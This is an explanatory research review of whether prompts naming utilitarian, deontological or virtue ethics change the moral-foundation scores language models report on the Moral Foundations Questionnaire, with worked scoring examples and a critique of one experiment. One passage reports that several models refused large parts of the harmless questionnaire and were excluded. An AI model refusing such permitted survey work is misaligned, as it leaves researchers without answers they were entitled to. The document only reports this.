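# Do utilitarian, deontological and virtue-ethics prompts reliably change the moral foundations that language models report?

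## What does the questionnaire measure, and what do the prompts ask for?

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, generate text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. A developer can shape a chatbot's answers with written instructions that the model processes before anything the user types. These instructions can tell the model to apply an ethical theory, for instance by answering as a utilitarian or a deontologist.

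Researchers also give language models surveys that psychologists wrote for people. One of these is the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ), which has 30 scored items and measures how much weight a respondent puts on each of five moral concerns. In a simple experiment that combines the two practices, a researcher has a model fill in the questionnaire without any ethical instruction, then again with one, and compares the scores. Interpreting the difference is harder, because the questionnaire comes from psychology and the instruction from moral philosophy, and the two fields have different aims.

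### Moral Foundations Theory

*Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) traces the theory behind the questionnaire to 2004. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.) Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist, and Craig Joseph wanted to explain how moralities can differ so much between cultures yet share the same themes. They reviewed work in evolutionary psychology, cultural psychology and anthropology, and proposed five candidate psychological "foundations" on which cultures build their moralities.

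Care concerns suffering and cruelty. Fairness covers justice, rights and equal treatment. Loyalty covers standing by one's group, such as a family or country. Authority covers respect for rank, tradition and social order. Purity covers disgust, chastity and the sense that some acts are degrading or unnatural even if nobody is hurt.

Psychologists call Care and Fairness the individualizing foundations because both protect individual people from harm and unfair treatment. Loyalty, Authority and Purity are the binding foundations, which hold groups together. Graham, Haidt and Nosek's *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (2009) reports four studies in which liberals endorsed Care and Fairness more than the other three foundations, while conservatives endorsed all five more equally.

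Haidt and his colleagues are describing how people make moral judgments. They claim that many people treat disobedience as a good reason to condemn an act, not that it is one. They also don't regard the list of foundations as final. Atari and colleagues split Fairness into equality (equal treatment and equal shares) and proportionality (rewards that match contribution), and wrote a second version of the questionnaire around six foundations, using data from 25 populations. Researchers who test language models have mostly used the older version, which has a single Fairness score.

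### From thirty ratings to five scores

The older version of the questionnaire dates from July 2008 and has two halves of 15 scored items each. *Mapping the Moral Domain* (Graham, Nosek and colleagues, 2011) describes its development in full.

In the first half, respondents rate how relevant a consideration is when they decide whether something is right or wrong, from 0 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant). One consideration is "Whether or not someone was cruel". In the second half, they rate how far they agree with a statement, such as "Compassion for those who are suffering is the most crucial virtue", from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The agreement scale goes from slight disagreement at 2 to slight agreement at 3 with no midpoint, so a respondent with no view still has to lean one way. The form also contains two unscored items, one of them about whether someone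 was good at math, to catch people who are not paying attention.

Each foundation gets three relevance items and three agreement items. Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, reprint the scoring key, and for Care the six items concern:

- emotional suffering (relevance)
- care for someone weak or vulnerable (relevance)
- cruelty (relevance)
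- compassion as the most crucial virtue (agreement)
- hurting a defenseless animal as one of the worst things a person could do (agreement)
- the claim that killing a human being can never be right (agreement)

Suppose a respondent rates these 4, 4, 5, 3, 5 and 1. The ratings sum to 22, so the foundation score is 22 divided by 6, or 3.67. Moving one item by one step changes the score by a sixth of a point, about 0.17. A shift of half a point can therefore mean that three items each moved one step, or that only one item moved, by three steps. You can't tell which from the foundation score alone.

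Not every study reports scores on this scale. The printed form gives sums from 0 to 30, which need to be divided by six. *Moral values, social ideologies and threat-based cognition* uses a scale from 1 to 6, so its scores need one point subtracted before comparison. It also follows the usual method of averaging Care and Fairness for the individualizing score and the other three foundations for the binding score.

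Two sets of averages show what typical scores look like. Graham, Haidt and Nosek's *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (2008) includes averages for politically moderate Americans. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025) reports averages for 15 models from six families (Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT, Grok and Llama) that answered the questionnaire with no role to play. Answers given without an ethical instruction or an assigned character are the baseline.

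| Foundation | Group | Moderate Americans | 15 models, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | individualizing | 3.37 | 4.11 |
| Fairness | individualizing | 3.42 | 4.41 |
| Loyalty | binding | 2.67 | 2.53 |
| Authority | binding | 2.75 | 2.55 |
| Purity | binding | 2.10 | 1.95 |

The gap between the individualizing and binding averages is about 0.9 points for the Americans and 1.9 for the models. So even without an ethical instruction, the typical model's answers lean strongly towards Care and Fairness, and its Fairness score can rise by only about 0.6 points.

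Respondents also do not have to trade one foundation off against another. They can give all 30 items a 5, and all five scores can rise or fall together. A rise in all five may only reflect more emphatic answering, without any change in the foundations' relative importance to the respondent, so it is useful to compare scores across foundations as well as look at each one.

The questionnaire has known weaknesses even with people. Psychologists use a statistic called alpha to check whether people answer the items on one scale consistently. It gets closer to 1 as the answers become more consistent, and 0.70 is conventionally acceptable. The protocol *The Effect of Moral Congruence of Calls to Action* cites values from 0.65 for Fairness to 0.84 for Purity, and Atari and colleagues note that alpha often falls below 0.70 in more diverse samples. They also note that the five-foundation structure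 fits human answers better than one or two factors do, but still not well by the usual standards. Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Morality*, found one cause in data from 464,229 people. Answers depend partly on whether an item asks about relevance or agreement, apart from its moral content, and the fit improves greatly when the statistical model separates the two kinds of item. It is also uncertain whether the scores mean anything comparable for a language model.

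### Three theories of what is right

Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone's well-being. Utilitarianism is the best-known form of consequentialism, the family of theories that judge by outcomes. Direct consequentialists judge each act by its results, while indirect consequentialists judge rules or character traits by their results and then judge acts by the rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* explains that indirect consequentialists hope in this way to avoid approving of, say, killing an innocent person for the sake of a better outcome. The word "utilitarian" alone doesn't specify which of these approaches is meant.

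Deontologists start from duties, and deontology takes its name from the Greek word for duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a kind of theory about which choices morality requires, forbids or permits. Unlike consequentialists, deontologists hold that a good result does not by itself make a choice right. The encyclopedia counts the categorical ban on acts like killing the innocent among the strengths of the approach.

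Virtue ethicists put character first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics*, they treat virtues and vices as the foundation on which other moral notions rest. The tradition goes back to Plato and Aristotle in the West and to Mencius and Confucius in the East. Its second central idea is practical wisdom, roughly the ability to see what honesty or kindness calls for in a particular situation, which virtue ethicists do not expect a list of rules to replace.

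In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is obvious that someone in need should be helped. A utilitarian would say that helping maximizes well-being, a deontologist that it follows a moral rule, such as doing to others as you would have them do to you, and a virtue ethicist that it is charitable or benevolent. All three recommend the same act for different reasons, so their recommendations alone don't distinguish them, and the questionnaire records ratings without reasons.

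### The wording of the prompts

An instruction that tells a model to adopt a named ethical theory is an ethical framing prompt. Huang, Pi and Mougan (2024), in *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models*, wrote three of them for use with the questionnaire, each two sentences long. The first sentence names the theory ("You are a utilitarian AI assistant", and so on) and the second explains it:

- For utilitarianism, the model is to believe that "optimal actions produce greatest good for the greatest number of people".
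- For virtue ethics: "You try to take actions that a virtuous person would take."
- For deontology, the model is to hold that an action's moral rightness "is determined by how well it follows norms".

The utilitarian prompt is close to the textbook slogan. The virtue-ethics prompt names no particular virtue, so the model has to rely on its training for an idea of what a virtuous person is like. The deontological prompt refers to "norms", which can just as well mean customs, while deontologists speak of duties that hold whatever other people expect. One of the Authority items is about conforming to the traditions of society, so a model could follow this prompt faithfully and still not answer as a deontologist would. Every prompt also combines a label with an explanation, and either could cause a change in scores.

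Ethical framing prompts differ from persona prompts, which instruct a model to answer as a described person. Costa and colleagues used 100 such descriptions. The person described need not hold any ethical theory, so persona experiments address the question only indirectly. They show how much a model's answers can change when it is assigned a character, but not how it responds to an ethical theory.

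### A theory of right and a survey of concerns

Huang and colleagues say that they prompt with normative approaches to morality and measure with a descriptive one. A normative theory is about what people ought to do. Given a situation, a utilitarian can work out a verdict and a reason for it, but the questionnaire yields only five averages, and no verdict follows from them. Huang and colleagues also say that Moral Foundations Theory as a whole has no procedure for cases in which two values conflict. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) similarly describes consequentialism and deontology as broad forms of moral argument, and the foundations as recurrent domains of intuitive concern.

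Kirgis (2025) notes in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* that Haidt began in 2001 from the view that individual and cultural intuitions drive moral judgment, rather than grand theories such as utilitarianism or deontology. His questionnaire grew out of research based on the expectation that such theories would explain little about how people make moral judgments.

Predicting scores from a moral theory requires an argument about how its followers would read the items. For example, one utilitarian might rate the relevance item about whether someone betrayed his or her group 0, because betrayal has no moral weight in itself, while another might rate it 4, because betrayals usually hurt people. Both can understand utilitarianism correctly and still read the word "relevant" differently.

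Political prompts are easier to evaluate because psychologists have measured how people with those politics score. When Abdulhai and colleagues instructed a version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to be politically liberal, they could compare its scores with those of actual liberals. In one human sample, the total distance between the model and liberals across the five foundations fell from 4.03 points to 2.53. Huang and colleagues replaced the political labels with ethical ones. They compared the resulting profiles with the baseline and with each other, but had no measured profile of human utilitarians to use as a reference.

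Some instruments measure utilitarianism more directly. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) uses the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, nine statements that a model rates for agreement, alongside the MFQ. A model whose scores changed on that scale but not on the MFQ would not be inconsistent, since the two measure different things.

### What a prompt can change

A system prompt is text that the developer of an application places before the conversation, usually without the user seeing it. The model processes it together with the user's message, and every word it produces depends on both. The prompt does not change the model's weights, the billions of numbers fixed by training that determine how it turns input into output. In a new conversation without the prompt, the same model gives its baseline answers again.

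So to say that a prompt "changed the model's values" can only mean that it changed the model's dispositions while the prompt was in force. Write $s$ for the system prompt, $q$ for an item, $y$ for a rating from 0 to 5 and $\theta$ for the weights. The model assigns each rating a probability $p_\theta(y \mid s, q)$, and the expected score for foundation $f$, with its six items, is

$$F_f(s) = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{q \in f}\sum_{y=0}^{5} y\, p_\theta(y \mid s, q).$$

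The effect of an ethical framing prompt is $F_f(s) - F_f(\varnothing)$, where $\varnothing$ stands for the baseline. Only $s$ differs between the two terms.

### Two ways of reading a rating

Because the model holds a probability for each rating, there is no single answer to look up. Researchers estimate it in two ways.

Researchers can sample a model's answers by asking the same item repeatedly and combining the results. Costa and colleagues asked each item ten times under each persona prompt, each time in a new request so that earlier answers could not affect later ones. They instructed the model to begin with a whole number from 0 to 5 and then give its reasoning. With 30 items and 100 personas, that made 30,000 requests per model. Abdulhai and colleagues asked each item 50 times and kept the most frequent answer, because an average might be a number that no human respondent could have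 chosen.

Where the provider of a model allows it, they can instead read the probabilities of the six digits directly. The model gives every possible next token (a word, a piece of a word or a digit) a raw score $z$. The probability of digit $n$ is then

$$p_n = \frac{\exp(z_n/T)}{\sum_{m=0}^{5}\exp(z_m/T)},$$

and the expected rating is the sum of each digit times its probability. $T$ is the temperature, a setting that concentrates the choice on the most probable token when it is low and spreads it out when it is high.

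The choice of method can decide whether a shift is visible. Suppose a model at a temperature of 1 gives the rating 3 a probability of 0.10, the rating 4 a probability of 0.60 and the rating 5 a probability of 0.30. The expected rating is 4.2. If an ethical framing prompt changes the probabilities to 0.05, 0.50 and 0.45, the expected rating rises to 4.4, but a majority vote would still give 4 because it remains the most frequent answer. Low temperatures can also hide a shift. Costa and colleagues sampled at 0.1, where the first of these distributions would produce a 4 about 999 times in 1,000, so ten identical answers reveal little about how probable the second most likely rating was.

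Reading the probabilities is cheaper and more exact, but few providers permit it. Costa and colleagues did it for five OpenAI models. The interface returns only the 20 most probable tokens, so they filled in a small value for any missing digit and found that this hardly affected the results. Kirgis, who used a related survey of short moral scenarios, could weight answers by probability only for xAI's models and for those OpenAI models that do not reason at length before answering. For the others, he averaged ten queries. Reading the probabilities also records the rating before the model has written any reasons, so a prompt that works mainly through written reasoning is less likely to show its effect.

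### Five tests

A prompt that shifts a model's scores may have produced a stable value, meaning a disposition that lasts while the prompt is in force and shows up across wordings, tasks and turns of a conversation. Calling this a value implies nothing about experience or belief. The shift may also be only surface responsiveness, where the answers follow the wording of the prompt or the test and nothing else changes. In 2023, Abdulhai and colleagues addressed part of this question by examining whether a model's scores hold steady across contexts, whether prompts can move them predictably and whether the change carries into another task. Five tests distinguish the two possibilities more fully.

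1. The scores move in the direction that the named theory implies, on the foundations where it implies a change.
2. The movement is larger than what repeated sampling, rewording the items or changing the answer format produces without any ethical instruction.
3. Under the same prompt, the model also judges dilemmas and acts differently in tasks that share no wording with the questionnaire.
4. The pattern belongs to the named theory, so that a rival theory or a general instruction to be ethical does not produce the same one.
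5. The change lasts through later turns of the conversation, including turns in which a user argues against it.

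## How would a utilitarian, a deontologist or a virtue ethicist answer the questionnaire?

A researcher can predict which way a theory should move the scores by working out how a consistent follower of the theory would answer each item. Another method is to look at how people who lean towards the theory actually score. The two methods disagree in places, most clearly on Loyalty.

### A utilitarian's Care score

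Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, take classical act utilitarianism as their standard because it is the original and still the best-known form of the theory. An act utilitarian judges each act separately by its effect on well-being. The positive side of the view, as they describe it, is that everyone's well-being counts equally, however near or distant the person is. The negative side is that no other moral rule limits the pursuit of well-being, including the rule against harming innocent people.

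A utilitarian wants to reduce suffering but would not get full marks on the six Care items. The ratings below are illustrative inferences from the theory, not survey results.

| Care item | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Someone suffered emotionally | 5 | Suffering is a loss of well-being |
| Someone cared for a weak or vulnerable person | 4 | Such care usually does good, but the weak count no more than others |
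| Someone was cruel | 4 | Cruelty usually causes suffering, though the motive has no weight in itself |
| Compassion is the most crucial virtue | 3 | Compassion helps, but a cool calculation may help more people |
| Hurting a defenseless animal is one of the worst things a person can do | 4 | Animal suffering counts, but many acts cause more of it |
| It can never be right to kill a human being | 0 | Killing is right whenever it has the best outcome |

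The ratings add up to 20, so the Care score is 3.33, close to the average for moderate Americans (3.37) and well below the baseline average of the 15 models that Costa and colleagues tested (4.11). A typical model's Care score could therefore fall by about 0.8 points if it began to answer as a consistent act utilitarian.

Of the six ratings, only the 0 is certain. If each of the other five were a point higher or lower, where the scale allows it, the score could be anywhere from 2.5 to 4.0. Even an act utilitarian who gave all five the maximum would score 25 divided by 6, or 4.17. The models' baseline average is already close to that, so a utilitarian prompt can raise Care very little without departing from the theory. If Care rises well above 4.17, the model is probably associating the word "utilitarian" with kindness rather than applying the theory to each item.

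### Why a utilitarian's other scores should be low

According to Kahane and colleagues, utilitarians deny that rules about fairness, hierarchy and purity have any authority of their own, which is why they were among the first to support legalizing homosexuality.

The clearest example in the questionnaire is a Purity item that says people should not do disgusting things "even if no one is harmed". An act utilitarian could object to such things only if they caused harm, so they would have to rate the item at or near 0. The same goes for the item about calling acts wrong because they are unnatural.

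Two of the Loyalty items are nearly as clear. An act utilitarian can't give special weight to love of country or agree that people should be loyal to relatives who have done wrong. The item about pride in one's country's history is less clear, because no theory of right action settles whether to feel that pride.

An act utilitarian would reject the Authority item in which a soldier obeys an order he disagrees with "because that is my duty", since they think obedience is right only if it has better results than refusal. But they could reasonably rate the relevance of chaos and disorder, which also counts towards Authority, at 4 or 5, because chaos and disorder usually hurt people. Their Authority score should therefore be low but not zero.

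Fairness is harder to predict. Utilitarians count everyone equally, and most would probably object to rich children inheriting a lot of money while poor children inherit nothing, since the money would do more good for the poor. But they can't agree that justice is the most important requirement for a society, because they put well-being first. They would consider a denial of rights relevant mainly because of its effects. Illustrative ratings of 2, 3, 3 for the relevance items and 2, 1, 4 for the agreement items give a Fairness score of 2.5, below the Care score of 3.33. In the baseline averages, Fairness is 0.30 points higher than Care, so a utilitarian prompt should reverse the order.

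A model that starts from typical baseline scores and reasons correctly from act utilitarianism would score lower on all five foundations, so a drop across all five doesn't necessarily mean that the model has lost its moral concerns.

A low Purity score would not be enough to identify the theory, though, because it fits most secular moral views. While developing their own survey of utilitarian views, Kahane and colleagues found a group of items about traditional morality, such as retribution and sexual conduct. They left these out, partly because the statistical fit was worse with them and partly because rejecting traditional rules is not distinctively utilitarian. Libertarians and many modern Kantians reject them too. The order of Care and Fairness is a better clue.

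### Two meanings of duty

The prediction for deontologists depends on where they think duties come from. Followers of the 18th-century philosopher Immanuel Kant hold that reason gives everyone the same basic duties, such as never treating people merely as a means, whatever their society expects. In everyday speech, however, doing one's duty often means following the rules of one's society or job. Huang and colleagues' deontological prompt, which refers to "norms", fits both readings.

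The choice between them matters most for Authority. The ratings here are again illustrative.

| Authority item | Kantian | Follower of social norms |
|---|---|---|
| Someone showed a lack of respect for authority | 1 | 4 |
| Someone conformed to the traditions of society | 0 | 5 |
| An action caused chaos or disorder | 2 | 4 |
| All children need to learn respect for authority | 3 | 5 |
| Men and women have different roles in society | 0 | 3 |
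| A soldier should obey an order he disagrees with, out of duty | 2 | 5 |
| **Authority score** | **1.33** | **4.33** |

The average baseline score for Authority is 2.55. A Kantian reading would lower it by about 1.2 points and a norm-following reading would raise it by about 1.8, so a researcher who predicts only that "deontology changes Authority" would be right under either reading. The soldier item is awkward for a Kantian because it doesn't specify the order. A promise to serve may be a reason to obey an unwise order, but it can't justify obeying an order to kill an innocent person. The item also contains the word "duty", so a model might agree only because the word matches its prompt.

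Kantians are easier to predict on Fairness. They believe that people have rights which others may not override, so they should rate the items about denied rights and justice highly. Their Fairness score should be at least as high as their Care score, unlike a utilitarian's.

The item about killing only partly separates deontologists from utilitarians. It covers every human being, while deontologists typically forbid killing innocent people. A deontologist who permits killing in self-defense has to disagree with the item, just as a utilitarian does. Strong agreement fits an absolute pacifist, which most deontologists are not. Kahane and colleagues also point out that many non-utilitarians would accept severe harm even to innocent people if refusing had catastrophic consequences.

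### Which virtues?

A virtue ethicist's answers would depend on which traits they count as virtues. Someone who values kindness and justice should score high on Care and Fairness. If they also value patriotism and respect for elders, they should score higher on Loyalty and Authority, and if they value chastity, higher on Purity.

Virtue ethicists also differ among themselves. In the *Analects*, Confucius says that among upright people a son covers for a father who has stolen a sheep. A virtue ethicist who follows him would agree with the item about loyalty to relatives who have done wrong, while one who puts honesty first might strongly disagree.

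Several relevance items describe traits or failings, such as cruelty, unfairness, disloyalty and lack of respect. A virtue ethicist could find all of them relevant, which would raise four foundation scores together. A model that simply answered more emphatically would show much the same pattern.

Two agreement items contain the word "virtue". One calls compassion the most crucial virtue and counts towards Care, and the other calls chastity "an important and valuable virtue" and counts towards Purity. A virtue-ethics prompt could increase agreement with both simply because they use that word. If each rating rose by two points and nothing else changed, Care and Purity would each rise by 0.33. A careful virtue ethicist, however, has reason to doubt the first item, since practical wisdom is at least as plausible a candidate for the most crucial virtue. A researcher can check for this wording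 effect by testing whether ratings on the other five items of each foundation also change.

### Do the theories settle enough answers?

The next table applies the same reasoning to two items for each foundation. "High" means relevant or agree, "low" means irrelevant or disagree, and "open" means followers of the theory could reasonably differ. The entries are inferences from the theories, like the ratings above.

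| Item | Foundation | Act utilitarian | Kantian | Follower of social norms | Virtue ethicist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone suffered emotionally | Care | high | open | open | high |
| Killing can never be right | Care | low | open | low | low |
| Someone was denied rights | Fairness | open | high | high | high |
| Justice is the top requirement for a society | Fairness | low | high | open | open |
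| An action showed love of country | Loyalty | low | low | open | open |
| Be loyal to family who did wrong | Loyalty | low | open | open | open |
| Someone conformed to traditions | Authority | low | low | high | open |
| A soldier should obey out of duty | Authority | low | open | high | open |
| Avoid disgusting acts that harm no one | Purity | low | open | high | open |
| Chastity is a valuable virtue | Purity | low | open | open | open |

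Nearly half of the entries are open, so a critic could object that almost any profile would count as a success for some version of some theory. The wording of the items is one reason so many entries are open. *Moral foundations theory and the narrative self* points out that the developers meant the agreement items to call for judgments in context, but the statements are rather general. The relevance items have a different problem, which is that two utilitarians can read "relevant" differently, so that one rates betrayal 0 and the other rates it 4.

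The objection is a good one against predictions from virtue ethics, which settles only three of the ten answers, but it is much weaker against those from act utilitarianism, which settles nine. Even the ambiguity about relevance may not change the predicted direction. A strict act utilitarian might rate the Loyalty items 0, 0, 0, 2, 0 and 3, for a score of 0.83. Rating the relevance of betrayal and disloyalty at 4 instead, because of the harm they do, would raise the score to 2.17, which is still below the models' baseline average of 2.53.

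The theories also imply very different answers to some items. The item on justice separates Kantians from act utilitarians, and the item on traditions separates Kantians from followers of social norms. An act utilitarian and a follower of social norms should be at opposite ends of the scale on disgusting acts that harm no one. These differences can cancel out in the five averages, so a researcher who wants to know whether a prompt conveyed a theory should report the item scores as well.

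### How people with utilitarian leanings answer

The ideal comparison would be questionnaire scores from philosophers who hold each theory. Kahane and colleagues surveyed philosophers about their theories, but they used their own survey, the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale.

The researchers began with 94 candidate statements and asked 11 professional philosophers, including Peter Singer, a leading utilitarian, to review them. After revising the list, they had 960 people answer 77 statements online. They chose the final nine using factor analysis, a method for finding which answers go together. Respondents rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

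Five of the statements measure impartial beneficence, the positive side of utilitarianism. One of these is that we should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone whose kidneys have failed. The other four measure instrumental harm, the willingness to hurt some people for the good of more. One of these is that torturing an innocent person is permissible if it's necessary to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds.

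To check the scale against expert opinion, Kahane and colleagues gave it to 81 people trained in moral philosophy, more than half of them graduate students. Their scores correlated at 0.76 with how utilitarian they considered themselves (on a range from -1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship). The two halves of the scale correlated with each other at 0.75 among these experts, but at only 0.14 among 282 members of the public and 0.07 in a French version described in *The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale*.

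People who have studied utilitarianism tend to accept or reject both parts of it, while most other people's views on one part are almost unrelated to their views on the other. Few of these other people are utilitarians in the full sense, and only 4% of the public sample averaged 5 or more on the scale.

This makes Care hard to predict from human data. Kahane and colleagues found that empathic concern, which is close to Care but not the same, had a correlation of 0.33 with impartial beneficence and -0.16 with instrumental harm. The French figures were similar, at 0.29 and -0.15. *The German translation of the Oxford utilitarianism scale* (Ambrasė, Hendrickx and colleagues, 2025) mentions an American study in which exceptionally altruistic people scored high on both impartial beneficence and Care, but also a Turkish one in which the relationship with empathy was reversed. A model's Care score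 should rise if it imitates people who care about distant strangers and fall if it imitates people who accept harm for the greater good.

Other psychologists have compared the foundations directly with answers to sacrificial dilemmas, in which killing one person would save several others. In the best-known version, a bystander can stop a runaway trolley only by pushing someone off a footbridge. In a sample of 307 people, those with higher Care and Purity scores were less willing to approve of the sacrifice, while those with higher Loyalty scores were more willing. Care and Purity explained similar amounts of the variation.

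The results for Care and Purity fit the theoretical predictions, but the result for Loyalty is the opposite of what act utilitarianism implies. Researchers can therefore use Loyalty scores to test how a model responds to a utilitarian prompt. A model that applies the theory should give lower scores, while one that reproduces the associations found among people who approve of sacrifices might give higher ones.

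The dilemmas are a poor measure of utilitarianism, however. Crone and Laham (2017), in *Utilitarian preferences or action preferences?*, note that the utilitarian choice in a standard dilemma always requires someone to act, so a person who prefers acting to standing by will seem utilitarian. *Sensitivity to moral principles predicts both deontological and utilitarian response tendencies* reports five studies with 1,218 people in total. People who were more sensitive to moral principles, such as the principle that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect, were both more reluctant to cause harm and more concerned to get the best outcome. Approval of a sacrifice therefore reveals less about a person's moral theory than the labels "utilitarian" and "deontological" suggest.

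Kahane and colleagues add that the dilemmas leave out impartial beneficence. In their public sample, instrumental harm correlated at 0.30 with psychopathic traits and 0.18 with social conservatism. The correlation with conservatism may help explain the result for Loyalty, since conservatives tend to score higher on the binding foundations. For this question, predictions derived from the questionnaire items are a better standard than the answers of people who merely approve of sacrifices.

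### Early results from machines

In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) gave both surveys to an AI system before chatbots became widespread. The Allen Institute for AI had released the system, Delphi, in October 2021 to judge everyday situations. Its developers had trained it on 1.7 million examples of people's moral judgments but had not given it a general ethical theory. Fraser and her colleagues wanted to know which principles it had picked up.

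Delphi could only classify statements as good, bad or neutral, not give ratings from 0 to 5, so the researchers turned each relevance item into ten statements and counted how often the answers treated the concern as important. Delphi also agreed with all the agreement items and rejected almost every direct negation. To find any differences between the foundations, they had to add milder opposing statements, such as one about being only rarely proud of one's country's history.

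On the adapted questionnaire, Delphi scored highest on Care and Fairness and lowest on Loyalty. On the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which Fraser and colleagues had also adapted, it agreed with every scenario about impartial beneficence and with none about instrumental harm. Delphi therefore had the high Care score that people might expect of a utilitarian, but rejected one of the two parts of utilitarianism that the scale measures. Fraser and colleagues did not test for virtue ethics because that theory is mainly about how a person should be, while Delphi judged actions and situations.

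Later language models showed a similar split without any ethical instruction. In *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) gave the Oxford scale to 15 models from 2023 and 2024. They used six versions of the instructions, some with the order of the answers reversed, and asked for each rating ten times per version. They set aside five of the 30 averages because the answers varied too much.

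Of the 14 models with a usable score for impartial beneficence, 11 scored above the public's average of 3.65. On instrumental harm, 10 of 11 models scored below the public's average of 3.31. The larger models endorsed impartial beneficence less strongly, and Claude 3 Opus scored 3.13, below the public average. Marraffini and colleagues concluded that the models did not match the philosophers of any one school.

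For models like these, a utilitarian prompt would have to produce its largest change on instrumental harm. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire is badly suited to detecting that change, because only the item on killing comes close to the subject. Even if a model switched from complete agreement with that item to complete disagreement, its Care score would fall by just 0.83 points.

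## What happened when models answered under each of the three theories?

Huang and colleagues appear to have published the only experiment that gives language models the questionnaire under a utilitarian, a deontological and a virtue-ethics prompt. The experiment takes up about a page of a 2024 paper that is mostly about how models persuade one another. It has results for OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B Instruct. GPT-4o's answers changed most under the utilitarian prompt, Mistral's varied the most overall, and Claude's barely changed.

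### The three models and the ones that refused

Each model answered the 30 items with no ethical instruction and under each of the three two-sentence prompts that name and briefly explain a theory. Huang and colleagues drew the foundation scores as radar charts, which have one axis per foundation and join the scores into a pentagon, but did not include a table of the scores.

The other models refused to answer large parts of the questionnaire, so Huang and colleagues left them out. They used eight models in their persuasion experiment, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two versions of Llama 3.1. If they also tried all eight on the questionnaire, they left out five.

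The refusals may have biased the sample, since a model that declines to rate chastity or patriotism could also respond differently to an ethical instruction. The paper doesn't report whether the refusals depended on the prompt. It would be interesting to know, for example, whether any model declined to answer as itself but answered freely as a utilitarian.

### How the scores moved

Huang and colleagues describe GPT-4o's baseline as well-rounded and report large deviations under the utilitarian prompt. They don't say in the text which foundations moved or whether the scores rose or fell. A consistent act utilitarian should score below the typical baseline on all five foundations and higher on Care than on Fairness, but the written description is too general to confirm either prediction.

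Mistral's scores were lowest under the utilitarian prompt, as predicted for act utilitarians, and highest under the virtue-ethics prompt, as predicted for virtue ethicists who find many failings relevant. Of the three models, Mistral's scores therefore came closest to shifting as the theories imply.

But the pattern could also arise if the prompts made the models answer more or less emphatically. The virtue-ethics prompt is close to a plain instruction to be good. If "You try to be a good person" raised Mistral's scores just as much, the rise would have little to do with virtue ethics.

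Huang and colleagues describe no result specific to the deontological prompt for any of the three models. Even a rough Authority score would have suggested whether the models took "norms" to mean Kantian duties or social customs.

### How much could be chance?

Huang and colleagues report no repeat counts or error bars for the questionnaire, and they call the changes in GPT-4o's scores significant without reporting a statistical test. They were more careful in the persuasion experiment, where they gave the models each scenario in six equivalent wordings to establish a baseline.

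An older model gives an idea of how much random variation to expect. Abdulhai and colleagues list how widely the ratings of DaVinci2, a version of GPT-3, varied on the first ten items over repeated queries in which they changed a sample answer in the instructions. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was typically about 0.7 points per item. If the items vary independently, a foundation score based on a single pass through its six items has a standard deviation of

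$$\frac{0.7}{\sqrt{6}} \approx 0.29,$$

and the difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of about $0.29 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 0.40$. A gap of more than 0.8 points would then appear by chance in about one comparison in 20.

Huang and colleagues' design allows 45 comparisons with the baseline (three models, three prompts and five foundations). If each model answered only once and its answers varied as much as GPT-3's, about two of the 45 would show a gap that large even if the prompts had no effect. The models may have varied less than GPT-3, and the researchers may have averaged many answers, in which case chance would produce far fewer such gaps.

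The experiment also has no neutral control prompt, a problem that repetition would not solve. The baseline has no ethical instruction, so any difference from it combines the effects of adding a prompt, calling the model an "AI assistant", naming a theory and explaining it. With only one wording per theory, nobody can separate these effects.

Abdulhai and colleagues, whose prompting method Huang and colleagues adapted, ran a rough control of this kind. They placed 50 randomly chosen dialogues from books, which contained no instruction about morality, before the questionnaire and measured how much the scores varied. DaVinci2's Fairness and Loyalty scores hardly changed, while its Care and Authority scores varied more. A shift in Care under an ethical framing prompt would have to exceed that kind of variation before anyone could attribute it to the theory.

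In Huang and colleagues' study, the scores of two of the three models differed between prompts, and one of those two moved in a plausible direction. The third model's scores hardly changed, and none of the prompts targeted a specific foundation. Their conclusion that targeted ethical prompts can align models with specific moral foundations therefore goes beyond their evidence.

### Why Claude 3 Haiku might not have moved

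Huang and colleagues suggest that Claude's steady scores may reflect less flexible moral reasoning. Training could have given the model firm values that a two-sentence instruction doesn't override. But in the same paper's persuasion experiment, Claude 3 Haiku was by far the easiest model to talk out of its initial decisions. Although an argument can change a model's answers when a short instruction doesn't, this result makes firm values a less convincing explanation.

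Claude may also have ignored the instruction. Researchers can test for this by asking the model a question that the theory clearly answers, such as whether it is right to kill one person to save five. If a model under the utilitarian prompt still answered no, its unchanged questionnaire scores would show only that it had not followed the prompt. Huang and colleagues report no such check.

Or the method may have been too coarse to detect a change. Abdulhai and colleagues warn that models trained with reinforcement learning for safety answer the questionnaire so confidently that the measurements lose sensitivity. In their data, DaVinci3, which they believe was trained this way on human feedback, gave identical ratings every time on five of the first ten items. If Claude is similarly confident, a prompt could change the probabilities behind its ratings without changing the ratings.

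Changes can also cancel out within a foundation. If the utilitarian prompt raised the relevance of emotional suffering by one point and lowered agreement that killing can never be right by one point, the Care score would stay the same, even though both answers moved as the theory implies. Item scores would show this, but the paper reports only foundation scores.

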